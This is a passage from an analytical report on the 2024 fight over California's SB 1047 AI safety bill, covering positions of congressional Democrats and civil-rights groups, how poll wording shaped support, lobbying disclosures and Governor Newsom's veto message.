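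Wiener replied that Congress often combines proposals on one subject in a single package, while California's legislators consider them one at a time, so nobody should expect one bill to solve every problem. The legislature had started the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still under consideration. He listed nine that he said he supported and added that some of SB 1047's corporate opponents were fighting those bills too. Gandhi agreed that SB 1047 did not address deepfakes or misinformation, but called the choice between present and future harm a "false dichotomy".

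They had the stronger argument. A bill's failure to address discrimination is a reason to pass another bill, and a reason to veto the first only if the two compete. The bills might have competed, since a governor may be willing to sign only so many controversial AI laws in one year, but Lofgren did not make that argument. Wiener's list of nine bills covered less than it appeared to. Eight dealt with fake or AI-generated content, including election deepfakes, sexual images and labels for synthetic media. Only AB 2930, on automated decision tools, was relevant to discrimination, and none addressed the environment or job losses.

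The letters are relevant to the claim that ethics groups contributed to the veto, because eight elected Democrats had given Newsom a version of the groups' argument by 15 August. Even if the argument persuaded him, that would not show that he heard it from the groups or drew any conclusion from their silence.

### Opposition from the governor's own party

Members of Congress have no formal say over a state bill, but Newsom had several reasons to listen to these nine. Supporters of the bill were already calling a veto surrender to Big Tech, and that charge would be harder to sustain if a former Speaker and a senior Democrat on the science committee had asked for one. Public disagreement among Democrats also made the Legislature less likely to unite to override him. The members could also reach him easily. Roll Call photographed Lofgren and Newsom sitting together at the Democratic National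 Convention a few days after the joint letter.

Industry lobbyists used the Democrats' opposition to support their case. Chamber of Progress and its allies cited the joint letter in their request for a veto, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter and Khanna's statement when it wrote to Newsom. Lovely later called national Democrats the industry's "most powerful allies". Before Newsom's decision, KQED had treated their opposition as a sign that industry pressure could succeed.

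This explains how the members could have influenced Newsom, but it isn't evidence that they did. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mozilla and the trade associations opposed the bill on many of the same grounds, and because the veto came after all their letters, we can't tell from it which ones mattered. Newsom may also have decided for other reasons and merely found the members' support convenient. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li would help lead the state's work on AI guardrails. That fits Pelosi's advice to consult her, but Li is a famous Stanford professor, and he would likely have known of her anyway.

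The members did not speak for their party either. More than three-quarters of California's roughly 40 House Democrats signed none of these documents. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Rivas nine days before the Assembly voted, and about three-quarters of Assembly Democrats still voted for the bill. The members' letters may have encouraged some of the others to withhold their votes, but the roll call does not show their reasons.

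Lofgren praised the veto in a statement the same day (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). She mentioned her letters but did not claim to have changed Newsom's mind. She also repeated that AI rules should rest on "empirical data" and come from the federal government.

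## Civil-rights, privacy and AI-ethics groups

Lofgren and her colleagues in Congress used an argument from AI ethics groups when they complained that SB 1047 neglected the harm AI already does, but the groups themselves did not side with them. Accountable Tech and Consumer Watchdog, which both campaign against the power of large technology companies, supported the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy offered conditional support, and the founders of the Transparency Coalition complained that Wiener had let the bill become too weak.

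The table separates recorded positions from public comments that took no side. A recorded position can be a registered position, a letter to officials, or a public appeal to pass or sign the bill.

| Group | Stance on SB 1047 in 2024 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) | Support if amended, in March and June | Recorded position |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended, in June | Recorded position |
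| Consumer Watchdog | Support | Recorded position |
| Accountable Tech | Support | Recorded position |
| Transparency Coalition | Criticised the August version as too weak | Public comment without a position |
| TechEquity | Committee staff quoted its general principles | Not on the committees' lists |
| ACLU California Action, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Center for Democracy and Technology, Common Sense Media, DAIR Institute, Data & Society, EPIC | None on the committees' lists | Not on the committees' lists |

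"Silence or opposition" is therefore a poor description of the groups whose views are known. It comes closest to being accurate for EFF, whose conditions would have removed most of the bill, and it is wrong for Consumer Watchdog and Accountable Tech. It may be right for some groups in the last two rows, but the lists are not enough to establish that, because a group that registered no position in April or June could still have written to the governor later, as NOW did.

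### What EFF wanted

EFF, a San Francisco organisation that defends civil liberties online, offered to support the bill if Wiener cut it down to CalCompute, the public computing cluster. In a 26 March letter to Senator Tom Umberg, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, EFF (2024) said it could not support the text as written. A bill about CalCompute alone would have left out the safety tests, the shutdown requirement and the rules for cloud companies, the parts the AI safety groups cared about most.

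Much of the letter is about the bill's vague wording. The definition of a safety incident included a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model, but the bill did not define "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". The list of catastrophic harms ended with other threats of "comparable severity", and EFF asked who would decide what was comparable and how. It feared that so few people would understand how to comply that only the richest companies could operate under the law.

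That fear made more sense in March than later. The March text had no cost threshold, so the bill might have covered cheaper models as training methods improved. After Wiener added the $100 million threshold, any developer of a new covered model could have afforded lawyers.

EFF also objected to criminal penalties for developers whose "positive safety determinations" turned out to be wrong. This overstated the danger, because the penalties were for perjury, which requires a deliberate falsehood. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the bill also excused a developer who made an error in good faith, reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. EFF answered that problems might take longer than 30 days to appear. The committee's analysis supports EFF here, as it quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the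 company spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. On that timetable, the reporting period would have ended months before the public could use the model.

The objection closest to EFF's usual work was about the records that cloud companies would have had to keep on their largest customers. EFF thought the bill did not say clearly enough when officials could demand these records or require a model to be shut down, which might let the government interfere with lawful uses of AI. Unclear limits on officials' powers can be a problem even when, as here, the rules would have applied to few customers.

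EFF argued that developers cannot control what people do with their models, quoting the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who used phishing as an example. A phishing email lures someone to a fraudulent web page. The email itself looks like any other, and the malicious part is the web page, which the model has no access to. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. In August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) raised a related worry about developers of open models.

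The example works well for text that is harmless in most settings, but less well for the weapons SB 1047 covers, because detailed instructions for making a dangerous pathogen are hazardous whoever asks for them, and a developer can test whether a model provides them. The passage discusses language models in general and does not mention the bill, so it does not show where Narayanan and Kapoor stood on it.

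Only one sentence of the letter directly makes the argument that Lofgren would use in August, that worrying about distant catastrophes "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". EFF called risk assessments good practice and said they "should be standard", but it objected mainly to how the bill turned that practice into law.

EFF liked CalCompute because it might give the public an alternative to a market that only large companies could afford to enter. It wanted California to fully fund the cluster so that it would not depend on the companies it was meant to compete with. The Future of Life Institute disagreed with EFF about the rest of the bill but shared its fear that the industry would take over CalCompute.

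Later amendments dealt with some of EFF's complaints.

| EFF's complaint in March | What happened to the provision |
|---|---|
| "Sustained sequence" and "unsafe behavior" were undefined | Both phrases had gone by June |
| The list of harms was open-ended | The final bill kept a category for harms of comparable severity |
| Developers could face criminal penalties | The safety determination went in June, in its renamed form, and the perjury penalty in August |
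| Cloud companies had to keep records on customers | The June text kept the seven-year rule; the final bill still made operators identify large customers |
| The state might not fund CalCompute fully | The final bill provided only for a plan, which itself needed money from a later budget |
| The bill should focus on CalCompute | It never did |

EFF's label had not changed by the hearing on 18 June, where its representative spoke among the opponents. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, remarked, "Threw me off there, EFF," according to the transcript published by CalMatters. Her confusion was understandable, because EFF's label placed it near the supporters even though its letter was closer to the opponents' position. Neither the letter nor the hearing shows where EFF stood after the August amendments, which removed one of its main complaints but did not meet its central request or bring CalCompute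 any closer to being built.

The position of Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, is less clear. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it as "support if amended", the same label it gave EFF, but did not report the changes the group wanted. That label can cover anything from correcting a clause to deleting most of the bill, so Oakland Privacy may have shared EFF's objection to the customer records or asked for something much smaller.

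### Support from Consumer Watchdog and Accountable Tech

Consumer Watchdog mentioned its letter supporting SB 1047 in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, an article published the day after Wiener announced his August amendments. The writer, Justin Kloczko, discussed the bill alongside others on discriminatory algorithms, driverless cars and children's data. The group was thus working on present harms when it backed SB 1047, which dealt with future harms.

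Consumer Watchdog based its argument on experience with social media. In an earlier article, it asked readers to imagine that companies like Facebook had been required 20 years before to show that their products were safe. Without such a law, it said, social media had disrupted elections and damaged people's mental health on a massive scale. Fund Her and NOW made the same comparison in September. The comparison is a reason to doubt companies that ask legislators to wait for proof of harm, though it doesn't show that AI will cause a catastrophe.

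Kloczko sounded more like the Chamber of Progress, which mocked the bill as science fiction, than like an AI safety group. He wrote that the bill aimed "to prevent Terminator 2 from coming true". Unlike the Chamber of Progress, he thought it was worth passing, because it would not stop companies from innovating or making money. He also noted criticism from the left that the bill largely let companies report on their own safety practices and that Wiener was too friendly to technology businesses. Consumer Watchdog regretted the August amendments but believed the bill's framework had survived them.

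Accountable Tech did more to mobilise the public. Before the Assembly's final vote on 28 August, it asked Californians to call their Assembly members, which by its own account produced hundreds of emails and dozens of calls. With 80 members, that was about one call each, so the campaign probably did little to change the vote. Its timing is more important than its size, because Accountable Tech acted while it could still persuade legislators, unlike the supporters who went public in September.

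Accountable Tech described its petition to Newsom as global, so an unknown number of the more than 7,300 signatories lived outside California. The petition shows that the group campaigned for the bill, but it is weak evidence that the governor's constituents pressured him.

Accountable Tech's appeal to Newsom to sign the bill cited deepfakes, AI impersonation of political candidates, and disinformation. SB 1047 did not regulate any of these unless they caused harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The connection to the bill was the companies' record on voluntary promises. Accountable Tech said the companies had pledged to protect elections while people kept using their products to deceive voters. If the companies did not keep those promises, their promises to test for catastrophic risks might be unreliable too. The argument depends on the claim that the companies broke their word, but it gives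 a group concerned with present harm a sensible reason to support the bill.

After the veto, Accountable Tech accused Newsom of having "caved to industry pressure". Consumer Watchdog, which saw SB 1047 as one of several losses, complained that he had publicised the AI bills he signed while quietly vetoing other technology bills, including one to protect children's data.

### The Transparency Coalition's complaint that the bill was too weak

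Unlike EFF, Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, the founders of the Transparency Coalition, criticized the bill for being too weak. Their non-profit wanted developers to disclose the data they used to train AI systems. They considered SB 1047 a fair-minded effort when Wiener introduced it, even though it didn't address training data. By 23 August, they thought industry lobbying had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog" (Eleveld and Jaisimha, 2024, *California SB 1047*).

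They complained that the Frontier Model Division had disappeared and that the Attorney General could now sue only after something had gone wrong. They compared this to letting an oil company drill carelessly and punishing it only after a spill. The bill had indeed lost its dedicated regulator, but their account of the lawsuits was less accurate because, like Consumer Watchdog, they overlooked the penalties for an imminent threat. Even under the March version, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Attorney General could obtain an order against a model only in response to harm or an imminent risk, so a developer's carelessness alone would not have been enough.

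Their claim that "requirements became suggestions" was also wrong, because developers' main duties remained mandatory. The new public reporting requirement should have pleased a group devoted to transparency.

More interestingly, Eleveld and Jaisimha feared that a weak law would let legislators ignore AI in later sessions, in the belief that SB 1047 had taken care of it. This is a better argument than Lofgren's complaint that the bill did not address present harm, because it explains how passing one bill could make it harder to pass others. It is still a guess about how legislators would behave. Laws sometimes make further laws easier to pass by giving a state officials and experience to build on. The two founders wrote that if the bill passed, they wanted it to become a foundation for more regulation, and they never asked legislators or Newsom to reject it.

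Wiener could not have satisfied both EFF and the Transparency Coalition. Deleting the developers' duties to win over EFF would have confirmed Eleveld and Jaisimha's fears, while restoring the regulator to please them would have brought back one of the agencies that EFF did not trust with customers' records. It is therefore doubtful that any single set of concessions could have brought all the critics concerned with present harm into the coalition. CalCompute was probably the best place to start winning them over, but it needed public money that the bill did not provide.

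### Groups missing from the committees' lists

TechEquity appears in SB 1047's record but took no position on the bill. Committee staff in both the Senate and the Assembly quoted its AI principles alongside the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* when introducing the bill to readers. In the next sentence, they wrote that the need for regulation was "especially urgent" for existential risks. The staff thus used the language of AI ethics groups to lead into a bill about catastrophe. TechEquity had published the principles in March as general guidance, and neither committee listed it as a supporter or opponent.

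Those principles do not show which side TechEquity would have chosen, because one of them gave it reasons both to like and to dislike the bill. That principle would require developers, vendors and companies that use AI to show that their tools do no harm, and would give regulators and private individuals the power to hold them to account. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models and let the Attorney General sue them. But it would not have covered vendors of ordinary hiring or housing software, and Wiener had refused to give private citizens a right to sue.

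Eight other organisations whose work might have led them to comment were missing from both lists:

- ACLU California Action, which lobbies for the American Civil Liberties Union's affiliates in the state;
- the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research institutes in New York;
- the DAIR Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google;
- the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to fight bias in AI;
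- the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which work on digital rights and privacy from Washington;
- Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group in San Francisco.

EFF's case shows why it would be a mistake to infer a shared attitude from these absences. EFF, a leading digital-rights group, was not on the Senate Judiciary Committee's published list of positions for the 2 April hearing. Someone who had only that list might have concluded that EFF did not care about catastrophic risk, was busy with other bills or had not noticed SB 1047.

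EFF was missing from the committee's April list of supporters and opponents, although it had sent the committee a three-page letter a week before the hearing. The letter stated EFF's position, criticised particular definitions and thanked the bill's sponsors for their continuing discussions. The omission was probably due to timing. The committee noted that its internet citations were current as of 26 March, the date on EFF's letter, so staff may have been finishing their analysis when it arrived. The list also had no obvious place for conditional support. In either case, the omission would be a matter of office procedure and not evidence of EFF's motives.

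Supporters could also be missing from the lists, as the Future of Life Institute was in June. Consumer Watchdog said it had written in support, but it was on neither list. It may have sent its letter after June or to someone other than the two committees.

These examples do not show that the ACLU or AI Now also wrote letters that staff overlooked. We can't establish why either group was missing without something it wrote or said about the bill.

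### Four possible reasons for staying away

Several reasons could explain why these groups are missing from the lists. The groups that did comment give some evidence about each reason, but they may not be typical of those that stayed off.

**Distrust of arguments about catastrophe.** EFF's letter provides some support for this explanation, but EFF still commented on the bill. Consumer Watchdog was amused by the Terminator scenario but supported the bill. The Transparency Coalition's founders, Eleveld and Jaisimha, admired the original requirement that developers prevent critical harm. Neither they nor EFF objected to the AI safety groups behind the bill. EFF praised the sponsors' goals on competition and fairness, and Eleveld and Jaisimha blamed the technology lobby for what had gone wrong. Some AI ethics groups may have stayed away because they disliked the AI safety movement, but none of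 these critics gave that as a reason.

**Objections to the text.** This explanation has the most evidence behind it. EFF objected to vague definitions, criminal penalties and customer records. The Transparency Coalition objected to weak enforcement and the lack of rules on training data, and Consumer Watchdog noted that the bill relied on companies' own reports. But groups with objections had good reasons to write, because a letter might have changed the bill. Objections therefore explain a conditional position or a critical article better than they explain a group's absence from a list. They could still explain an absence if the group disliked the text but did not want to be seen siding with Google and Meta.

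**Priority for other bills.** Many other bills in the Legislature were closer to these groups' concerns. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis mentioned SB 892, which would have set privacy and non-discrimination standards for AI that the state bought, along with bills on training data and on labels for AI-generated content. The Transparency Coalition supported the training-data bill, AB 2013, but also wrote about SB 1047. Consumer Watchdog followed several bills at once. It also reported that privacy advocates had criticized AB 2930, the main bill on discriminatory algorithms, so the missing groups were not necessarily all campaigning for that bill.

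A group's priorities better explain why it didn't campaign on the bill than why it took no position, since registering a position takes only a letter. But before a group signs one, someone has to read a long bill, decide what it means and often get approval from colleagues. Because Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, a careful organisation would have had to do some of this work more than once.

None of the five groups that commented cited limited staff or a national focus as a constraint, though organisations seldom announce that they are too busy to take a position. Distance alone did not prevent involvement, since Jaisimha was a Seattle entrepreneur and NOW is a national organisation. A national focus is still a plausible explanation for the absence of the research institutes in New York and the advocacy groups in Washington, which would have had to choose among bills in many states. It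 is a weak explanation for Common Sense Media, which has its headquarters in California, and it cannot explain the absence of ACLU California Action, whose job is to lobby in Sacramento. Even there, a small team facing more than 50 AI bills in one session could not have given them all equal attention.

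## Opinion polls and lobbying records

The absence of so many civil-rights and privacy groups would have hurt SB 1047 most if its supporters lacked something those groups could supply, such as public approval, money or organised members. Several polls measured public approval, but all came from organisations with a stake in the bill. California's lobbying filings record some of the money.

### Who polled whom

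The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Economic Security Project Action, the national affiliate of another co-sponsor of the bill, paid for YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours strict regulation, ran four more polls. AIPI's *New Poll*, which announced the July results, says part of the institute's mission is to "pressure lawmakers to take action". AIPI wrote the questions for the last poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill.

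Opponents outnumbered supporters in only one poll, which The American Prospect identified as the California Chamber of Commerce's. Rosenblatt (2024) presented the results for the polling firm Bold Decision in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* without naming the Chamber.

| Interviews in 2024 | Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Margin of error (points) | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
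| 18–22 May | David Binder Research for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters | ±3.5 | 77% | – |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | ±5.2 | 59% | 20% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | ±4.9 | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision for the California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | ±3.1 | 28% | 46% |
| August | AIPI | – | – | 70% | – |
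| 11–13 September | YouGov for Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | ±3.1 | 78% | 12% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | ±3.5 | 62% | 25% |

The YouGov poll covered the whole country, so it is weak evidence of what Newsom's own voters thought. Its best-known figure, 80 per cent, slightly exaggerates support for the bill. YouGov found that 78 per cent supported the bill and 10 per cent were not sure. When it asked whether Newsom should sign, the published results listed only "sign it" (80 per cent) and "reject it" (20 per cent), with no undecided voters. The SB 1047 coalition reported this as "80% of Americans support this", and Economic Security California Action cited 80 per cent support again on the day of the veto.

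### How the wording shaped the answers

The Binder and Chamber polls produced results 49 points apart, although both surveyed likely California voters within three months of each other. Most of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. Binder and YouGov described the bill in almost the same words, which the table shows alongside the Chamber's wording.

| | Chamber poll | Binder and YouGov polls |
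|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | "create a new California state regulatory agency" | Make companies "test for safety risks before releasing" AI systems |
| Who would have to comply | "small startup companies" | Developers of the "most powerful AI systems" |
| What could trigger a penalty | Not following "orders from state bureaucrats" | Failing to test or "adopt reasonable safeguards" |
| The penalty | "tens of millions of dollars in fines" | Being "held accountable by the Attorney General" |
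| The danger described | Companies "taking investment and jobs away from California" | AI "shutting down the power grid" or "creating biological weapons" |
| The other side's argument | None | None |

Each phrase in the Chamber's column is a reason to oppose the bill. Bold Decision also primed respondents just before asking about SB 1047. It told them that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Eighty per cent said it was very or somewhat important. The SB 1047 question then included the claim that the bill might drive the industry away.

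Rosenblatt concluded that voters "express great concern" about the effects of laws like SB 1047 on innovation and jobs. But none of the questions in his memo asked voters whether they had that concern. Bold Decision raised the concern itself, then asked respondents whether they supported the bill.

The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came directly from the bill's language, citing the text on penalties. It had a point about the size of the fines, and the bill still included a new regulator at the time of the interviews. But the reference to small start-ups was misleading, because few of them would have trained a covered model. The Attorney General would also have had to sue to obtain penalties. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill called it "really badly biased" and was surprised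 that opposition had reached only 46 per cent.

The supporters' wording was more accurate, since the bill did require tests and safeguards, but it was just as one-sided. Binder told respondents about biological weapons and "reasonable" precautions but not about compliance costs or open-source models, so they had little reason to oppose the bill. Support rose from 77 to 82 per cent after Binder gave respondents more information about the bill's core provisions, but this shows only that hearing more of the supporters' case raised support slightly.

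### The polls that included both sides

The September poll is the best available measure of opinion in California. AIPI wrote it with Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the main question first gave the opponents' case, that the bill could centralise power in the industry and harm open-source AI, and then the supporters' case about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sixty-two per cent of respondents supported the bill, as did 53 per cent of Republicans.

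AIPI's July poll, which found 59 per cent support, presented the supporters' case first and quoted opponents as calling supporters fearmongers. The two polls differed in wording and in the order of arguments, but both found majority support, so most people who had just heard a short description of the bill probably did favour it. Some doubt remains despite Ball's help, because both polls used online panels and AIPI published both. AIPI also found 65 and 70 per cent support in August, but these figures do not establish that support was growing, especially as it was back at 62 per cent in September.

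Support was also weaker when respondents learned who was on each side. Later in the September poll, AIPI named Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, SEIU California and others as supporters, and Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed, start-ups and investors as critics, and summarized each side's arguments. Only 48 per cent now sided with the supporters and 33 per cent with the critics. AIPI also listed "numerous academic and civil society organizations" among the critics, which overstated civil-society opposition, since few civil-rights or privacy groups had come out against the bill. This question came closer than any other published one to testing whether such groups could sway the public, but its results cannot separate their effect from Pelosi's.

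The argument about present harm did not persuade many people either. AIPI grouped it with the opponents' arguments about concentration of power and the need for federal action. Fifty-four per cent of respondents preferred the supporters' arguments, and 28 per cent preferred the opponents'.

Question wording also affected answers about federal action. In the Chamber's poll, voters preferred federal AI policy to state policy by 51 per cent to 25. In AIPI's poll, 47 per cent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34 per cent thought only the federal government should handle the issue. Many people may have preferred a national law but still wanted a state law if Congress didn't pass one.

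### Approval that cost respondents nothing

Poll respondents could agree with a description of SB 1047 in a few seconds, without already knowing that the bill existed, ranking it against other problems or doing anything about it. The Chamber's pollster found that 87 per cent of likely voters had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but people can hear about AI without having a view on a bill.

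AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), which gives the full July results, shows how support shrank as the questions became more practical.

| July question | In favour of the bill | Against the bill | Not sure or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support this legislation? | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Should Newsom sign it? | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Should your legislators vote for it? | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Would a legislator's support make you more or less likely to vote for them? | 38% | 16% | 47% |

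Almost half of respondents said their legislator's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. A large share, 38 per cent, said it would make them more likely to vote for the legislator, but people are poor judges of what will sway them in an election months later, when they will also be weighing other issues.

The Latino Community Foundation (2024), which had registered its support for SB 1047 in June, polled 902 Latino voters in California. Eight in ten said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who wanted to regulate AI to make it "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 75 per cent in the foundation's poll supported the bill itself. But when asked about the top issues facing the country, voters overwhelmingly named living costs, housing, jobs and the economy.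 AIPI, which had a strong incentive to stress public concern, also acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues.

Politicians on both sides acted as though they could ignore these polls. AIPI found more Republican voters for the bill than against it in July, but only two Assembly Republicans voted for it in August. In AIPI's *Poll* of early August, 56 per cent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, 16 per cent wanted to remove it, and 69 per cent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. Ten days after the interviews ended, Wiener removed the division and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat. He had good reasons to compromise, but he evidently did not expect voters to punish him for it.

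His office also read too much into one result when it claimed, in a release on the California State Senate website, that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. AIPI's July figures showed support at 64 per cent among tech workers and 59 per cent among all voters. The five-point gap is smaller than the margin of error for the whole sample, and the margin for tech workers alone would have been wider.

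### What the lobbying filings can and cannot show

Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September 2024, more than any other organisation and nearly 90 times as much as it spent in the same months of 2023, according to CalMatters (2024). Google opposed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it, so the total looks like evidence that lobbying money caused the veto.

Most of the money Google reported went to two groups that ran advertisements against two other bills, which would have made large platforms pay for journalism. The Computer & Communications Industry Association received $7 million, and the California Taxpayers Association received $2.75 million. The remaining amount, about $950,000, also covered much more than SB 1047, since Google's report listed more than 30 bills, along with the governor's office and several state agencies.

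Nobody outside Google can tell how much of its spending went to lobbying on SB 1047. Organisations that employ lobbyists in California report a total for each quarter but do not have to say how much they spent on each bill (CalMatters, 2024). They also do not have to disclose which officials they met or which of their lobbyists worked on which bill. Adding up the opponents' totals would count the $7 million twice, because it appears in both Google's filings and the trade association's.

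Wiener told CalMatters that Google's lobbying seemed more focused on the journalism bills. He said the company's activity on SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave" and was "much more online and on social media". His account is credible because it weakens his own side's story that Big Tech bought the result.

Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision. The legislators had already voted on the bill, and Newsom received none of the money.

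Meta, another opponent, reported nearly $366,000 for the quarter. On the supporters' side, SEIU reported nearly $3.4 million for the whole year, according to CalMatters (2025). SEIU took positions on hundreds of bills, so its total, like Google's, does not show how much it spent on SB 1047. Only one other labour group, the California Teachers Association, spent more than $1 million, so none of the bill's other union supporters spent nearly as much on lobbying as SEIU.

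These figures leave out the three co-sponsors, the California Chamber of Commerce, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, so they can't be used to compare what each side spent on SB 1047. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action accused wealthy technology companies of mounting a "multi-million dollar campaign" against the bill. That is plausible given the companies involved, but it can't be confirmed from a quarterly total.

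Opponents bought access more visibly by hiring lobbyists with close ties to Newsom. The American Prospect reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney to press the governor for a veto. Y Combinator hired its first California lobbyist. Neither hire required a budget close to the size of Google's.

### How each side used the other's funding

Opponents such as Garry Tan questioned the supporters' motives by pointing to their links to effective altruism, including the Center for AI Safety's funding from Open Philanthropy. Critics also accused the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, of a conflict of interest because he held shares in an AI company. He gave up about $20 million in equity in response, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose account is sympathetic to him.

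The link to Open Philanthropy is relevant to who shaped the bill because it connects one co-sponsor to a movement especially worried about human extinction. It does not show that the bill was bad, and it has little bearing on Economic Security California Action, which supported the bill with different aims.

Supporters made similar accusations. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of "little tech", but both had invested in OpenAI. Garrison Lovely, writing in The American Prospect, also added up campaign contributions to Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, the three Silicon Valley Democrats who opposed the bill. Over their careers, the three had received more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors, and another $1.5 million from software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill. These totals include donations from employees, many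 of whom may have lived in the politicians' districts. Most of the money probably had nothing to do with SB 1047.

### What the supporters had to offer Newsom

Newsom could not reasonably have concluded that Californians disliked the bill. Democrats in AIPI's July poll wanted him to sign it by 66 per cent to 7. The Chamber's poll result would have been a weak basis for a veto because of how the question was worded.

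Newsom could reasonably have concluded that a veto would do him little political harm. Few voters seemed likely to choose a candidate because of SB 1047, and he was already in his second and final term. Supporters claimed that his office received 4,000 calls in September, which suggests an active campaign but not widespread anger among voters.

Among SB 1047's supporters, SEIU, SAG-AFTRA and the California Federation of Labor Unions each had far more members than any AI safety group, and SEIU had a substantial lobbying budget. The record contains no evidence that these organisations made the bill a priority or threatened consequences if Newsom rejected it. Support from more civil-rights groups would have added little to the bill's poll numbers and probably not much money. Those groups might have helped if they had persuaded their own members to treat a veto as a serious breach, but none of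 the unions or women's groups is known to have done this before Newsom decided.

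## Newsom's stated reasons and reports of who influenced him

Newsom explained the veto in a letter to the State Senate, and he had discussed the bill in public before he decided. Reporters and campaigners offered other explanations, including a possible run for president and the influence of wealthy donors, well-connected lobbyists and Nancy Pelosi. Hardly anyone who described private pressure claimed to have witnessed it.

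### The veto message

The full letter appears in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), a file dated 8 October. The letter's passages on catastrophe and evidence match those in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) from the California Governor's Office.

Newsom conceded more to Wiener than most opponents had. He agreed that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and wanted safety protocols and enforceable penalties for bad actors. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. OpenAI had urged him to leave AI regulation to the federal government, as Fortune reported, and so had Lofgren and the California Chamber of Commerce. Newsom rejected that argument but objected to this bill on four main grounds.

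Newsom began with the definition of a covered model, asking whether the law should look at cost and computing power or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". The Assembly privacy committee had already admitted that computing power was a rough proxy for danger. But the threshold only determined which developers had to assess their models. Whether they could then release those models depended on actual risk. Without a threshold, the state would have needed some assessment from far more developers, including the small companies that opponents said they were defending.

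Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system would be used in risky settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Andrew Ng had also argued for regulating AI by how it is used. Regulation by use suits general-purpose models poorly, because the same model might draft emails for one customer and help another design a pathogen. Someone who stole a copy of the model could also put it to high-risk uses.

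Newsom also objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered. The bill's text supports this objection more than he acknowledged, because the state could not have lowered the $100 million minimum and so could not have extended the rules to a cheap but dangerous model. But the veto left expensive models outside the bill's rules too. The blogger thezvi, a critic of the veto, did "not buy for a second" that Newsom thought the bill was not comprehensive enough. That is only an opinion about Newsom's sincerity, but Newsom did not propose applying the bill's duties to smaller models.

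Finally, he wanted rules that could adapt to the technology and were based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", apparently meaning a study of how AI's abilities and dangers were developing. He cited work by the US AI Safety Institute and his own agencies. The bill had some flexibility, since developers would have written their own safety protocols and the state would have revised the computing thresholds every year. Its tests, audits and incident reports would also have produced more of the evidence that Newsom wanted before he accepted the rules.

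Newsom did not mention open-source models, start-ups, developers' liability or the shutdown requirement, although opponents' letters had emphasized all four. He had raised open source himself less than two weeks earlier.

### His remarks in May and September

The California Chamber of Commerce reminded Newsom of his warning about chasing "a shiny object," which it said he gave at UC Berkeley, but he gave it in San Francisco on 29 May, at a summit on generative AI. UC Berkeley and Stanford hosted the summit with two state agencies (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit*, 2024), which probably explains the mistake.

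Newsom warned that "if we over-regulate, if we overindulge, if we chase the shiny object", California could end up in "a perilous position", according to White's (2024) Politico report, *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI*. White took this as a signal to legislators, who were advancing dozens of AI bills. Government Technology's *AI Summit* reports that Newsom also complained that legislators' understanding of AI varied and said, "We don't want to screw this up."

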